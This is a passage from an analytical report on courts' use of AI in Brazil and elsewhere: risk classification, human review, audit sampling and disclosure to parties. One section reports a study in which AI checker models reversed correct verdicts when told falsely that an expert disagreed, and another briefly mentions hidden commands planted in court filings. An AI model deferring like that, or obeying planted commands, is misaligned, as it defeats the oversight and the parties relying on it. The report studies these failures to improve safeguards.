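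Article 6(3) can be read to mean that any one of the four situations is enough, or that the system must also have no material influence in fact. On the first reading, a broad definition of "preparatory" would cause the same trouble as in Brazil. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the European Commission to issue guidelines on classification with practical examples. An example about draft judgments would help courts a great deal, but the guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means.

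Madeira Dezem gives the model an outcome and an earlier text, and it writes reasons for the new case. His method might qualify for an exception, because the model doesn't influence who wins. Clarifying the sentences of a complete judgment would count as improving finished human work, but here the model writes the reasons itself. Those reasons matter to the losing party, who has to attack them on appeal, so a cautious supplier would treat the tool as high-risk.

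The supplier's description also matters in the EU, where a system's risk class depends on the intended purpose stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A supplier who thinks a listed system is not high-risk must document why. If a court applies the law to cases using a general chatbot that was not offered for judicial work, the court can count as the provider of a high-risk system under the Act and take on the provider's duties. This closes one way around the rules, but enforcement depends on someone finding out that a judge is using the chatbot.

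The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales has a much simpler list of tasks. It accepts AI for summarising text and for administrative work, and advises against using it for legal research and analysis. The customer's draft contains legal analysis, so a judge who follows the advice would not ask a public chatbot for it. But the guidance's stated reason is that current chatbots' analysis is unconvincing, and that reason weakens as models improve. A rule based on the parties' right to have a judge decide would not have this problem.

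### When a score counts as the decision

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice looked at the effect on the person. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks. A woman whose loan application had failed after a negative score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. The company told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

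The case turned on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

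The Court of Justice wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making the decision, the woman could have asked the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would not have had to explain a decision it hadn't made.

The bank customer could face a similar gap. The judge signs the judgment but can't explain why the model gave weight to the signature and none to the sales call. The supplier knows more about the model but doesn't decide the case. If the judge almost always follows the drafts, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the draft itself is the decision, even though the judge formally signs it.

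The ruling can't be applied directly to courts, however. It concerned a score from a separate company and a contract with a bank, and the court interpreted a data protection rule, not a rule about judging. A decision isn't solely automated if the judge really examines the file, and Article 22 allows even solely automated decisions when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In criminal cases, a separate directive applies instead of the GDPR. Data protection authorities also can't supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so someone in the customer's position would need another body to enforce her right. A judge must also give her own reasons, which a bank refusing a loan generally doesn't have to do in the same way.

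Whether a judge "draws strongly" on suggestions is also hard to measure, because a judge can agree with a suggestion without relying on it. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the score almost as often when the judge hadn't seen it as when the judge had. Likewise, a judge who signs 97 of 100 correct drafts might have reached the same result in all 97 without them. To measure reliance, a court has to compare decisions made with and without the suggestion, or at least record the judge's view before she sees it.

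Another disadvantage of a test based on effects is that the court can apply it only after the tool has been in use for a while, when the first litigants have already received their judgments. The test can also give different answers for two judges who use the same tool. Its great advantage is that it covers sorting. If a label suspends a litigant's case before anyone reads her petition, applying that label is the decision to suspend, even if an annex makes the task look clerical.

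### Rules about what the judge does

In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court examined how a judge in Cartagena had used ChatGPT. It was one of the first rulings by a constitutional court on a judge's use of a chatbot. The judge had decided a claim for an autistic child whose family sought treatment without fees. His ruling of January 2023 included questions he had put to ChatGPT, such as whether a child with autism is exempt from fees for therapy, and its answers.

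Answering these questions is close to deciding the case. To answer "Is this child exempt?", the model must apply the law to the main fact of the case, and a Brazilian court could classify that use under AR4. The Constitutional Court nevertheless found no violation of due process, because the judge had used ChatGPT after he had reached and justified his decision, so the tool had not replaced him. It also set out principles for the use of AI, including transparency and responsibility, and ordered the council that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines.

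If the judge in the bank customer's case decided against her before asking for a draft, the draft would count as support under the same reasoning. If the model proposed the dismissal and the judge then looked for mistakes, the answer is less clear. The Colombian judgment doesn't require judges always to decide first, but that case was easy because the judge had done so. Without that fact, the customer could argue that the judge only approved the model's decision.

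It makes sense to ask whether the judge decided before requesting a draft, because the order determines whether she has a view of her own to compare with it. But the order is difficult to prove. In Cartagena, the judge included the conversation with the AI in the ruling, and the reasons could largely stand without it. Usually, a higher court sees only the finished judgment, which can look exactly the same whether the judge requested the draft after deciding or relied on it to decide.

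Some rules avoid questions about order by reserving the result for the judge. In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a policy for its district courts that bars anyone from using AI tools to arrive at findings, relief, orders or judgments. The policy clearly rules out using a model to find that the customer consented. It is less clear whether a judge may use a model to put the judge's own finding into words, because the tool then helps to write the judgment but not to reach it. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts consist of general principles, including human oversight and responsibility. They can guide a court that writes its own rules, but they don't classify a draft as support or decision.

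The manual of the judges' school in Rio also separates support from decision by giving the judge sole responsibility for interpreting the law, weighing the evidence and choosing the solution. Queiroz reports that AI may list the evidence, identify the points in dispute and structure the reasons, but should not turn one side's allegations into proven facts or choose which version of events prevails. One can check a draft against these limits, which makes them more useful than the slogan that AI supports and the judge decides. For example, if a bank's customer disputes the signature on a contract, a draft that says "the customer signed the contract" turns the bank's allegation into a fact. The draft could instead say "the bank submitted a copy with a signature, which the customer disputes". But a draft that dismisses the claim has to choose a version, so under the manual's rule the judge must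 have made that choice herself.

### The same draft under each criterion

The customer may receive the same four pages in each of the following situations. Only the work behind them differs.

| How the draft came about | Judged by the task | Judged by the effect on the customer | Judged by the judge's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge decides, and the model writes the reasons | Doubtful: the model applies the law in the reasons but doesn't choose the result | Little effect on who wins | Support |
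| The model proposes the result, and the judge checks it against the file | High-risk | Depends on how often the draft changes the result | Support if the checking is real |
| The model proposes the result, and the judge reads the draft quickly and signs | High-risk | The draft is in practice the decision | Replacement, if anyone can prove it |

A court can classify a tool by task before the first case. It knows whether the tool can propose a result, and it can plan tests and an impact assessment accordingly. But this criterion doesn't distinguish a judge who checks the file from one who doesn't, although that difference can decide the customer's case. The other two criteria do, but they require information that a court lacks when it launches a tool.

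A court can therefore reasonably treat a tool as high-risk if it can propose a result, whatever the judges promise to do with it. Critics have a fair point that this puts extra duties on careful judges and may push others towards private chatbots that no court monitors. Slow approval of a court's own drafting tool, which at least keeps records, could leave the parties worse off. The answer is to speed up the assessment rather than reclassify the tool, because calling a proposed dismissal a "supporting text" doesn't help the judge notice a forged signature.

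A tool's low-risk label under BR4 also no longer depends entirely on the judge's habits if the software won't start a draft until she has entered who wins and on which main grounds. An assistant might still fill in the fields for her, or she might enter "dismiss" without opening the file. But the court could examine this feature before launch, and the national committee could ask for it when a court claims that its tool only writes down what the judge has decided.

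## Human review that can catch a wrong suggestion

Most court rules on AI rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. A judge who scrolls through a draft and signs it has reviewed it in some sense, but whether she would have noticed a mistake depends mostly on her working conditions and on what she compares the draft with. Software can require her to enter who wins before it starts a draft, but it can't ensure that she has read the file before she does so.

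### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs the authority to depart from the suggestion. Brazilian judges formally have this authority under Article 32 of the CNJ's Resolution 615, which says an AI system may not bind its users to its output or restrict their final authority. The article covers everyone in the court who uses the system, including assistants and clerks.

Reviewers also need access to the material behind the suggestion. Article 32 gives them the right to examine the generated text, the data used for it, and the system's premises and method. A sorting tool can meet this requirement fairly easily by showing the similar cases that led to a label. A language model can't do so in the same way, because it keeps no record of why it left the customer's refusal out of a summary. In practice, access to the case file matters more, because a judge who can open the transcript of the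 sales call doesn't need to know how the model weighed it.

Competence means knowing both the law and the tool's usual mistakes. A new assistant can check that a precedent exists but may not know that a later ruling has narrowed it. The resolution requires training on the risks of AI. This training would probably help most if it used real errors from the court's own tool, because a general warning about invented citations doesn't teach anyone to look for a missing phone call.

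A reviewer must also be able to reject a suggestion without being penalized. The second approval that RisCanvi requires and the alerts that some Chinese courts send to supervisors both discourage disagreement. Rejecting a suggestion can also create more work. If a judge rejects five of the day's 20 drafts and needs 40 minutes to write each replacement, she spends more than three hours on them. A court that ranks its judges by output then punishes careful review, even if no rule mentions overrides. The court can reduce this penalty by letting the judge request a new draft with the opposite result as easily as she can sign the first one. If it asks for reasons when she overrides a suggestion, it should also ask for them when she accepts one.

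All of this is worth little without time, and Resolution 615 sets no minimum time for review.

### A different check for each task

Checking every AI output in full would use up most of the time the tools save, so a court has to match the check to the task.

| Task | Suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Random samples of flagged and unflagged filings, and a person's check before any label suspends a case | There are too many labels to check each one, and nobody sees the missed cases |
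| Deadlines | A check of every date | There is one right answer, and a mistake can cost a party her appeal |
| Summaries and precedents | Opening the source of each statement, after reading the pleadings | Sources expose false statements, and pleadings expose some omissions |
| Suggested outcomes | The judge's own view, recorded before she sees the suggestion | She needs something to compare the suggestion with |

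Two programs with separately maintained calendars can calculate every deadline, so that a clerk needs to review only those on which they disagree. Both calendars may lack the same local holiday, so a person should also check every filing that the software marks as late. If it marks 300 of 10,000 filings a month as late and each check takes three minutes, these checks take 15 hours a month.

According to Queiroz, the 2026 manual from the Rio de Janeiro judges' school divides the use of AI in a judge's office into six stages and tells judges to check every legal reference against the original source, including whether the precedent supports the argument. Reading five precedents at ten minutes each takes 50 minutes, though in repetitive cases the judge will usually know them already.

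The manual also requires offices to preserve the sources and identify contradictory information, which makes disputes less likely to be hidden in a summary. It warns of mistakes in transcribed testimony and of accidental changes to amounts, dates, deadlines and conditions. Such changes are easy to miss because the rewritten text still reads well. If "the bank must repay the charges from March 2024" becomes "the bank must repay the charges since March 2025", the customer loses a year of refunds.

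The view a judge records before seeing a suggested outcome must be independent of the tool. If she bases it on a summary by the same model that writes the draft, both her view and the draft can miss the customer's refusal, and their agreement will falsely reassure her. She should at least read the petition, the reply and the document on which the dispute depends.

### Errors that survived the final reading

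Several Brazilian courts have published decisions with traces of AI tools still in them. In February 2026, an appeal court in Minas Gerais acquitted a man whom a lower court had convicted of raping a 12-year-old girl. Correio Braziliense's *Decisão que absolveu estuprador foi publicada com trecho em IA* (2026) reports that page 45 of the ruling contained an instruction to improve a paragraph's presentation and reasoning, followed by two versions of that paragraph. The second version was a line shorter and had the same meaning.

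The acquittal caused an outcry for reasons mostly unrelated to software, and the leftover instruction doesn't show that a model influenced the decision. The judge seems to have written the paragraph himself and asked the model only for better wording. But neither he nor the colleague who joined his opinion removed the instruction before publication.

A more worrying example is a labour appeal ruling from Rio de Janeiro, in a case where a refuse collector sought compensation for an illness he attributed to his work. The published opinion included a line introducing a draft of the reasoning, in the judge's own style, that analysed the medical expert's report. According to Exame's *Juiz do TRT do Rio publica decisão com prompt de IA* (2026), the judge told the news site Jota that he used only the court's own tools, to help organise ideas and wording, and that the decision remained his. He called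 the line an isolated review error that did not affect the content. He may be right about the result, but the line suggests that the model drafted the analysis of the main evidence, which goes well beyond improving a sentence.

He also mentioned that he was filling in at the appeal court without the usual permanent staff and had a heavy caseload. In September 2026, Pedrosa (2026) reported in *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* that another published order, from Santa Catarina, contained the instructions given to the AI.

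These cases can't show how common poor review is, because journalists hear only about traces that someone finds. But a stray instruction is about the easiest error to spot in a judgment. A reviewer who misses it could also miss a wrong date or an omitted objection, which are harder to notice because the text looks ordinary.

### A second model as checker

A simple word search could have found some of these leftovers, and a second language model could look for subtler errors. The Rio manual allows AI in the final review to point out omissions, contradictions, possible discriminatory bias and information that belongs to another case. The judge must then verify each alert and decide what to correct.

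Suppose a model drafts 1,000 judgments and gets 100 wrong. A second model flags 80 of those and 45 of the 900 good ones. The judge can concentrate on these 125 drafts, and the other 875 contain only 20 errors, or 2.3%. This would be a large improvement if the two models made their mistakes independently, but they have probably learned from many of the same judgments. If a shared misunderstanding accounts for 50 of the 100 errors, the second model misses those and, at the same 80% rate, catches only 40 of the other 50. The unflagged drafts then contain 60 errors, or 6.6%, and the judge may read them less carefully because they have passed a check.

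A checking model can also defer to what others have said about the work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models as checkers of other AI systems' work, such as repairing software, moving database records and verifying claims on the web. The checkers could inspect files and run tests. In some runs, the researchers added one false sentence to the instructions, saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the one the checker gave without that sentence.

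The false sentence led the checker to reverse up to 40% of the verdicts it had got right. In one example, the checker confirmed that all 200 database records had arrived and still marked the work as failed. For the two Claude models tested, between two thirds and three quarters of the harmful changes followed this pattern, in which the model found the right answer and then deferred to the supposed expert. Even when the remark came from someone who admitted to only skimming the work, the checker reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

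The Claude models changed correct verdicts somewhat more often in runs where they took more steps to investigate, while the two other models did so less often. Being told in the note that there was an error influenced the main model far more than being asked to look for one. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect of the notes but did not remove it, and they also made the models ignore notes that were right.

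None of these tasks involved legal work, so we can't assume the 40% applies to courts. The effect could be larger there, because a judge can't run a test to check a finding that the customer consented. Brown and colleagues saw fewer changes on software repairs, where the checker can run tests, but they did not directly measure whether testability was the reason.

A court that uses a second model should therefore not tell it who wrote the draft or that the judge has approved it. The court should also ask narrow questions whose answers a person can verify in a minute, such as whether every witness named in the draft appears in the file. Asking whether the judgment is correct can lead the second model to judge the evidence as the first did, with the same blind spots. If the court wants a second opinion on the outcome, the second model should work from the pleadings without seeing the draft.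 Any disagreement should go to the judge, who should not shorten her own review when the models agree.

### Ten minutes per decision in Balsas

In Balsas, the court's internal affairs office became suspicious and acted after one judge's monthly average rose from 80 decisions to 969, Veja reported. At 160 working hours a month, which allows for holidays and leave, the time available for each decision fell from two hours to about ten minutes.

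At two minutes a page, a judge can read five pages in ten minutes. The petition and reply in a contested claim can easily run to 25 pages, so reading them and a four-page draft takes almost an hour. A judge who did only this could decide about 160 cases a month, twice the earlier output in Balsas. In simple repetitive claims, where a proper check might take 15 minutes, the judge could decide 640. Even that is well below 969, and judges also hold hearings and manage an office.

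But the average doesn't show how he divided his time, and Veja doesn't break down the 969 decisions by type. If 800 of them closed cases that the parties had already settled and took two minutes each, the other 169 would get 47 minutes each, which might be enough. Three full-time assistants would also add about half an hour of staff time per decision, although he presumably had assistants when he decided 80 cases a month. The repeated errors and contradictory passages in his judgments are better evidence of poor review than the number of decisions alone.

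Veja's report of June 2026 mentions no finding against him, and his suspension during the investigation is not one.

His defence, that he followed all the CNJ's recommendations, is hard to assess from outside, partly because the rules set no measurable standard. Under Resolution 615, a judge who uses a commercial language model must guide, interpret, verify and revise its output, but the resolution doesn't specify how long the judge must spend on this or which documents to check. A judge who reads every draft in full could therefore believe he has complied without ever opening the case file.

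### What output and override figures reveal

A court should look at how many cases each judge decides, because the figures are easy to collect and hard to dispute. A sudden twelvefold rise is a good reason to read some of the judgments. But a normal figure offers little reassurance, because a judge who decides 80 cases a month may spend the time on hearings and sign whatever the model drafts.

Override rates seem closer to the point, because they record how often the judge departs from the suggestion. Yet two offices with the same rate can have very different results:

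| Per 1,000 drafts | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong drafts overridden | 50 | 50 |
| Right drafts overridden | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong decisions | 60 | 10 |

Both offices override 60 drafts, but Office A issues six times as many wrong decisions as the other office because its tool is worse and its judge misses half the errors. Nobody could detect this difference from the override rate without also knowing how many drafts were wrong.

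A very low override rate is more informative if the court has tested the tool. If independent readers found that 5% of a sample of drafts were wrong, a judge who catches just half of the errors should override about 25 drafts in 1,000. If she overrides none, she is almost certainly not checking. The rate can also help compare judges who use the same tool and are randomly assigned cases. If most override around 6% and one overrides 1%, someone should read a few of that judge's decisions. The court should not turn the rate into a target, because a judge can easily meet it by changing correct drafts.

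A court needs usage logs to calculate any of these figures. The court in Minas Gerais, Brazil's second largest by number of judges, has its own drafting and summarising tool, linked to its case files. The judge who heads its AI committee told Folhapress that the platform records which judge used it, in which case and with what instructions. An auditor could use these records to check whether a judge told the tool what outcome to write or asked it to suggest one. But a judge's assistant elsewhere in the state said his office still uses ChatGPT and other private tools without reporting it, so the most careless offices may be missing from the logs.

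Logs also can't show how carefully a judge read. Software could record how long she had the bank's contract open, but she might have been on the phone. Judges may reasonably object that such monitoring threatens their independence, especially if the people who decide on promotions can see the data.

A court can measure what share of errors its judges catch by planting some in draft decisions. It could take closed cases, prepare drafts with one serious mistake each and mix 50 of them into the ordinary work of several offices over a few months. The software would block these drafts from publication, so no party would be at risk. If the judges catch 30, their catch rate is about 60%, although with only 50 drafts the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 46% to 74%. The court should tell judges about the test in advance and keep individual results confidential. The warning will make them more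 careful for a while, so the measured rate will probably be too high. It would still be more informative than asking judges whether they always review the drafts, because nearly all of them say yes.

### How many outputs to audit

An auditor who checks a random sample of outputs can find errors that the reviewers missed. Suppose 1% of a tool's outputs are wrong. The chance that a randomly chosen output is right is 0.99, and the chance that n such outputs are all right is 0.99 to the power of n. The auditor wants this chance to be at most 5%:

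0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

She therefore has to check 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This number is practically the same for a court with 50,000 outputs as for one with five million.

If she finds no error in 299 checks, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. If she finds one, the rate could be anything from almost zero to about 1.9%, and she needs a larger sample to estimate it more precisely. The calculation assumes that she recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only 80% of them, she has to find no error in 373 checks to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%.

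The time needed depends on the task. Checking 299 theme labels at three minutes each takes 15 hours, which any large court can manage every month. Checking 299 draft judgments against their files at an hour each takes one person almost two months, so a court might do it once a year or after each change of model.

Random sampling is poor at catching rare errors, even serious ones. Suppose a tool drafts 10,000 judgments in bank cases and treats a forged signature as proof of consent in 20 of them. A random sample of 299 judgments has only a 45% chance of including at least one of those errors. If the error rate were one in 10,000, an auditor would need to check about 30,000 judgments to have a 95% chance of finding one.

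A targeted sample can do much better. The auditor could search the petitions for words such as "forged" and "never signed". If the search returns 100 cases that include 16 of the 20 bad drafts, she can find all 16 by checking those 100 files. She should also look at drafts that go against people without lawyers, and at cases about medicine, custody or detention, where a mistake does the most harm. For a sorting tool, she could check the filings that scored just below the threshold, since missed cases are more likely to be there than among filings with very low scores.

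Targeted samples can't replace random ones, because the auditor has to guess in advance what might go wrong, and only a random sample can turn up errors that nobody thought of. The 16% error rate in the targeted sample is also not an estimate of the tool's overall error rate, because she chose those cases for being risky. If a court mixes the two samples, the combined figure won't measure the error rate for either the risky cases or the whole caseload.

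### Review duties under Resolution 615

Brazilian rules give auditors some of the material they need for this work.

| Article | Applies to | Duty | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | High-risk systems | Record automated sources and the degree of human supervision, and keep automatic logs of the system's operation | Logs only where technically possible |
| 14 | High-risk systems | Assess the impact on rights continuously, with regular audits and corrections | The national committee must first set the technical requirements |
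| 19 and 21 | Drafting with generative AI, and other automated products | Record the use of AI in the court's internal system | Shows that someone used AI, not that anyone reviewed it |
| 32 and 34 | All systems | Let users examine and correct the output, and require human supervision | No minimum time or method |
| 42 | All courts | Report adverse events to the national committee within 72 hours | The period starts only when someone identifies the event |

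The duty to record the degree of human supervision comes closest to giving an auditor the information they would want, but the resolution doesn't define the degrees. A court could make the record useful by including whether the judge entered her own view before the draft appeared, which sources she opened and what she changed. If it records only "reviewed by judge: yes", every case will look the same.

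A court that classifies a drafting tool as low-risk does not have to record supervision or to audit the tool as part of an impact assessment. It must still monitor the tool, log its use and let judges correct the text.

Article 42 defines adverse events as incidents that harm the system's operation, data security or the provision of services. A leak or a breakdown clearly counts. A judgment that wrongly dismisses a claim because of a faulty draft probably also harms the provision of services, but a court could argue that this is an ordinary judicial error for the appeal court to correct. An error that the judge catches before signing hardly fits the definition, even if the same tool is making that error in 50 other offices. The report must describe the incident, its causes and the measures taken, but the court may never be able to establish why a language model left out a fact.

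Article 2(V) makes human participation and supervision at every stage of an AI system's development and use one of the foundations of the rules. Read literally, however, it exempts auxiliary tools that make accessory or procedural services more efficient, as well as tools "for decision support", whose output most needs review.

That reading can't be right for the final decision. Article 34 requires human supervision without mentioning decision support, and Articles 19 and 20 forbid judges from letting a language model decide without their verification and review. The best way to reconcile the provisions is to read Article 2(V) as relaxing supervision at intermediate stages, so nobody has to watch each step of a tool's search for precedents. Even then, a court could cite the exception to justify leaving a sorting or summary tool unsupervised until the judge receives the result, when she can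 no longer see a case or fact the tool left out.

### Powers to audit, and the lack of published results

The national AI committee has wide formal powers. The CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026) established its rules of procedure, which let it order audits, set their minimum frequency and fix deadlines for correcting problems. Under these rules, it is also responsible for ensuring that courts' AI systems are audited before launch and at regular intervals afterwards, "whenever possible". The committee must publish an annual report, which under Resolution 615 must include audit results.

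The rules don't show that anyone has used these powers. In Estado de Minas' *O novo Comitê Nacional de IA*, the committee's incoming chair, Rodrigo Badaró, described updating the Sinapses register and building a system for responding to incidents as work still to be done in early 2026. The rules of procedure followed in April, more than a year after the CNJ adopted the resolution. By then, the twelve months that courts had to bring existing tools into line had run out.

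The best-documented checks so far have followed scandals, as in Balsas. After the hidden command in Parauapebas, Veja reported that the STJ had decided to search its cases for similar attempts. In June 2026, the CNJ approved a protocol on such manipulation. The STJ's search is a targeted check, but it examines what lawyers file and doesn't measure how often a court's tool is wrong.

Auditing the simpler tools would take too little time, for a judiciary with some 19,000 judges, to justify a delay. If each of the 174 models in Sinapses needed 299 checks of three minutes, the work would take about 2,600 hours, or 16 months for one full-time auditor. The committee's members would need staff, because they do this work without extra pay alongside their regular jobs. Drafting tools would take far longer to audit, and among these the committee would do well to begin with those that can propose an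 outcome.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who ran experiments with Yiling Chen on how people use risk scores, doubts that policies requiring human review protect anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies from around the world. He argues that most people cannot do what the policies expect, because they fail to tell good advice from bad and follow or override it for the wrong reasons.

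Green also argues that if review doesn't work, requiring it makes matters worse by legitimising flawed tools. An agency can answer any doubt about a system's accuracy by pointing to the person who has the last word. The supplier can say that the system only offers support, and the agency can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. He would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for the decision at all and present evidence that the proposed human review works. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

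The Brazilian rules are open to this criticism. They allow a court to treat a drafting tool as low-risk because the judge supervises it and finalises the text, but they do not require evidence that judges catch the tool's errors.

Defenders of human review can rightly reply that the law gives the decision to the judge, and that the parties are entitled to her decision whether or not she is good at spotting a machine's mistakes. Green's argument is not a reason to remove her. But her duty to decide doesn't imply that she should receive a suggestion, and a court that can't show that she handles suggestions well can give her the file without one.

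Human oversight sometimes works. In Dane County, the judge spared many arrestees unnecessary bail by overriding the risk score. Green's first claim is therefore too pessimistic if it means that human review is never worthwhile. But the score didn't clearly improve the judge's decisions, so arrestees might have done just as well without it. This supports Green's demand that agencies justify the tool before they discuss who will supervise it.

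A practical objection to Green's procedure is that public approval takes time, and judges who can't get a court tool will use a private chatbot that keeps no log for the court, as judges in Brazil already do. The procedure would suit a national system that sorts cases or proposes outcomes in thousands of them, but it would be excessive for a spelling checker. For drafting tools, a court could run a shorter version of his test by piloting the tool in a few offices, planting errors and publishing how many the judges caught. If they caught 30 of 50, the court would have to justify accepting the 20 missed errors for the sake of speed, or limit the tool to writing up outcomes that the judge had already decided.

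## Disclosure, challenge and responsibility

Judges will miss some wrong suggestions, however well a court organises its review. A party who loses because of one has a strong reason to look for the mistake, and often knows the facts better than anyone in the court. But she can't object to a faulty AI summary if she doesn't know it exists, and her objection will achieve little if nobody is accountable for the error.

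### Register, log and notice

Courts can disclose their use of AI at three levels. They can list the systems they use in a public register, record in an internal usage log that someone used AI in a particular case, and notify the parties that the court used AI in their case.

Brazilian courts must provide the first two. Article 25 of Resolution 615 requires the CNJ to publish a list of the courts' AI systems, with a plain description and the risk class of each, and to update it at least every 12 months. Article 21 requires electronic case systems to show on their main screen which AI models and versions they run. From these sources, the customer could learn that her court uses software to group petitions and considers this low-risk, but not whether the software had grouped hers.

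The usage log may contain that information, but it exists for statistics, monitoring and possible audits, and the resolution doesn't expressly let the parties see it. Queiroz also argues, in discussing the manual for judges in Rio, that keeping an internal record is not the same as informing the parties.

Disclosing AI use is mostly optional. Articles 19 and 33 let judges choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped write it, and the CNJ's March 2026 amendment did not change this. Most judges who use AI never mention it. Article 33 also requires courts to inform "external users" about AI in the services they receive, for example through notices and guides. But the resolution defines external users as people who interact directly with a court's AI system. That clearly includes someone who asks a court's chatbot a question, but it may not include the customer, whose petition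 the software sorts in the background.

### For and against telling the parties

In August 2026, a South African judge disclosed the use of ChatGPT in Absa Bank v Masina, a dispute over a repossessed Mercedes. The buyer, who lost the case, claimed that the bank had not counted some of his payments. According to the technology news site ITWeb, the judge wrote in the judgment that ChatGPT had been used to match the buyer's records with the bank's ledger, and that a personal check had shown the result to be accurate.

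Because of this disclosure, the buyer knows which part of the judgment to compare with his bank statements, but the disclosure came only after he had lost. If the judge had sent both sides the comparison before deciding, he could have pointed out a missing payment without an appeal. Arthur Goldstuck, a technology analyst, told ITWeb that judges should disclose AI help with disputed evidence and keep a record of the input, the output, the model and the checks.

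The main argument for mandatory notice is that people can't contest a step they don't know about. A judge who has to disclose that a model assessed the evidence also has a reason to check that assessment more carefully.

One objection is that a general notice would soon become meaningless. With 84% of Brazilian judges using AI, a sentence such as "the court may have used AI" could appear in nearly every judgment, and readers would ignore it. Judges also don't disclose which human assistant wrote a paragraph or which textbook they consulted. And if disclosure invites appeals, some judges will hide their use of AI or move to a private chatbot.

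The number of complaints would depend on what triggers the notice. Suppose judges use AI in 10,000 judgments a year, but the tool proposes the outcome in only 1,000 of them. If 5% of notices lead to a complaint and each complaint takes half an hour, the court would spend 250 hours a year on complaints if it sent notices in all 10,000 cases. Sending them only in the 1,000 cases would reduce that to 25 hours and still reach the people with most reason to complain.

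Resolution 615 contains a weaker argument against notice. Article 1 says that people should know about the use of AI where applicable, without harm to the "efficiency or credibility" of proceedings and decisions. But if learning how the judge prepared a judgment would make it less credible, the losing party has even more reason to know.

A sensible rule would require disclosure when a tool has suspended or grouped a case, selected or assessed disputed evidence, or proposed the outcome. Judges could decide whether to disclose corrections to grammar and style. If the tool belongs to the court, its logs could show when someone has described a proposed outcome as "help with wording".

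### What a party needs to know

| Possible error | What the party needs | When she needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The label and its definition, whether software applied it, and the cases it treated as similar | Before the label suspends or ends her case |
| Summary | The text of the summary | Before the judge decides |
| Draft | Whether the tool proposed the outcome, and which documents it received | With the judgment, while she can still appeal |

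She doesn't need the source code for any of this. Two or three of the supposedly similar petitions would help her challenge a wrongly assigned theme more than a description of the algorithm would.

A party can also find omissions in a summary much faster than the judge can. The customer remembers refusing the insurance on the sales call, so she would notice within minutes that the summary leaves this out. Showing the summary to both sides would therefore be a quick way to check it. Judges might object that the summary is part of their private working notes, and each side would probably try to add its whole case. The court could limit replies to one page of missing facts, with page references, and share only summaries that the judge uses in place of reading the attachments.

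When a model drafts a judgment, the customer can often challenge it successfully without knowing that AI was involved. Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure treats a judgment as lacking reasons if it ignores an argument that could change the result, or applies a precedent without showing that it fits the case. She can first ask the same judge to correct the omission and then appeal. Knowing that a model wrote the draft mainly helps her lawyer find such flaws.

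Some information is available only to institutions. If there are signs that a system violates fundamental rights, Article 5 of Resolution 615 gives the bar association and prosecutors access to the system's impact assessment and lets them ask the national committee to consider an audit. This makes sense for a fault that affects hundreds of people, but it won't reopen the customer's case.

### Loomis and the secret score

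Eric Loomis knew that a risk score had played a part in his sentence, but he couldn't find out how the score worked. In 2013, Wisconsin charged him in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk. The judge mentioned this rating and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

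In State v. Loomis (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check whether his COMPAS score was accurate, because the company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. He also argued that the score judged him by the behaviour of a group and improperly took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that the score drew on his own answers and on public records, so he could check that information. The trial judge also had other reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without the score.

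But the court barred judges from relying on such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Sentencing reports that include a COMPAS score must warn judges that the tool's method is secret, that it relies on group data, and that some studies have questioned how it treats minority defendants.

The court is right that a defendant can check the inputs. If a clerk has wrongly recorded a missed hearing, he can see the error and correct it. But he can't see whether the program gives missed hearings too much weight, or whether the score is accurate for people like him. Outsiders can test a secret score by comparing many people's scores with what they later did, as ProPublica did in 2016 with more than 7,000 people arrested in Florida. A single defendant awaiting sentence can't do this. The warnings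 alert the judge to doubts about the score but give no guidance on how far to discount it.

### A leftover line in Esquel

A defendant in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, didn't know that AI had been used in his case. In June 2025, a judge sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The defence had challenged the main evidence, which was security camera footage and an expert's comparison of the images with the man and his car. The section of the judgment that rejected these challenges came after a line that read, in translation, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

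The defence appealed on the evidence and the sentence, and the appeal judges came across the line themselves. They annulled the conviction in October 2025. In the leading opinion in the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), Judge Carina Estefanía wrote that they would never have discovered the use of AI without that line. They didn't know which tool the trial judge had used or what he had asked it to do. She concluded that neither the appeal judges nor the parties could trace his reasoning on the two most important pieces of evidence.

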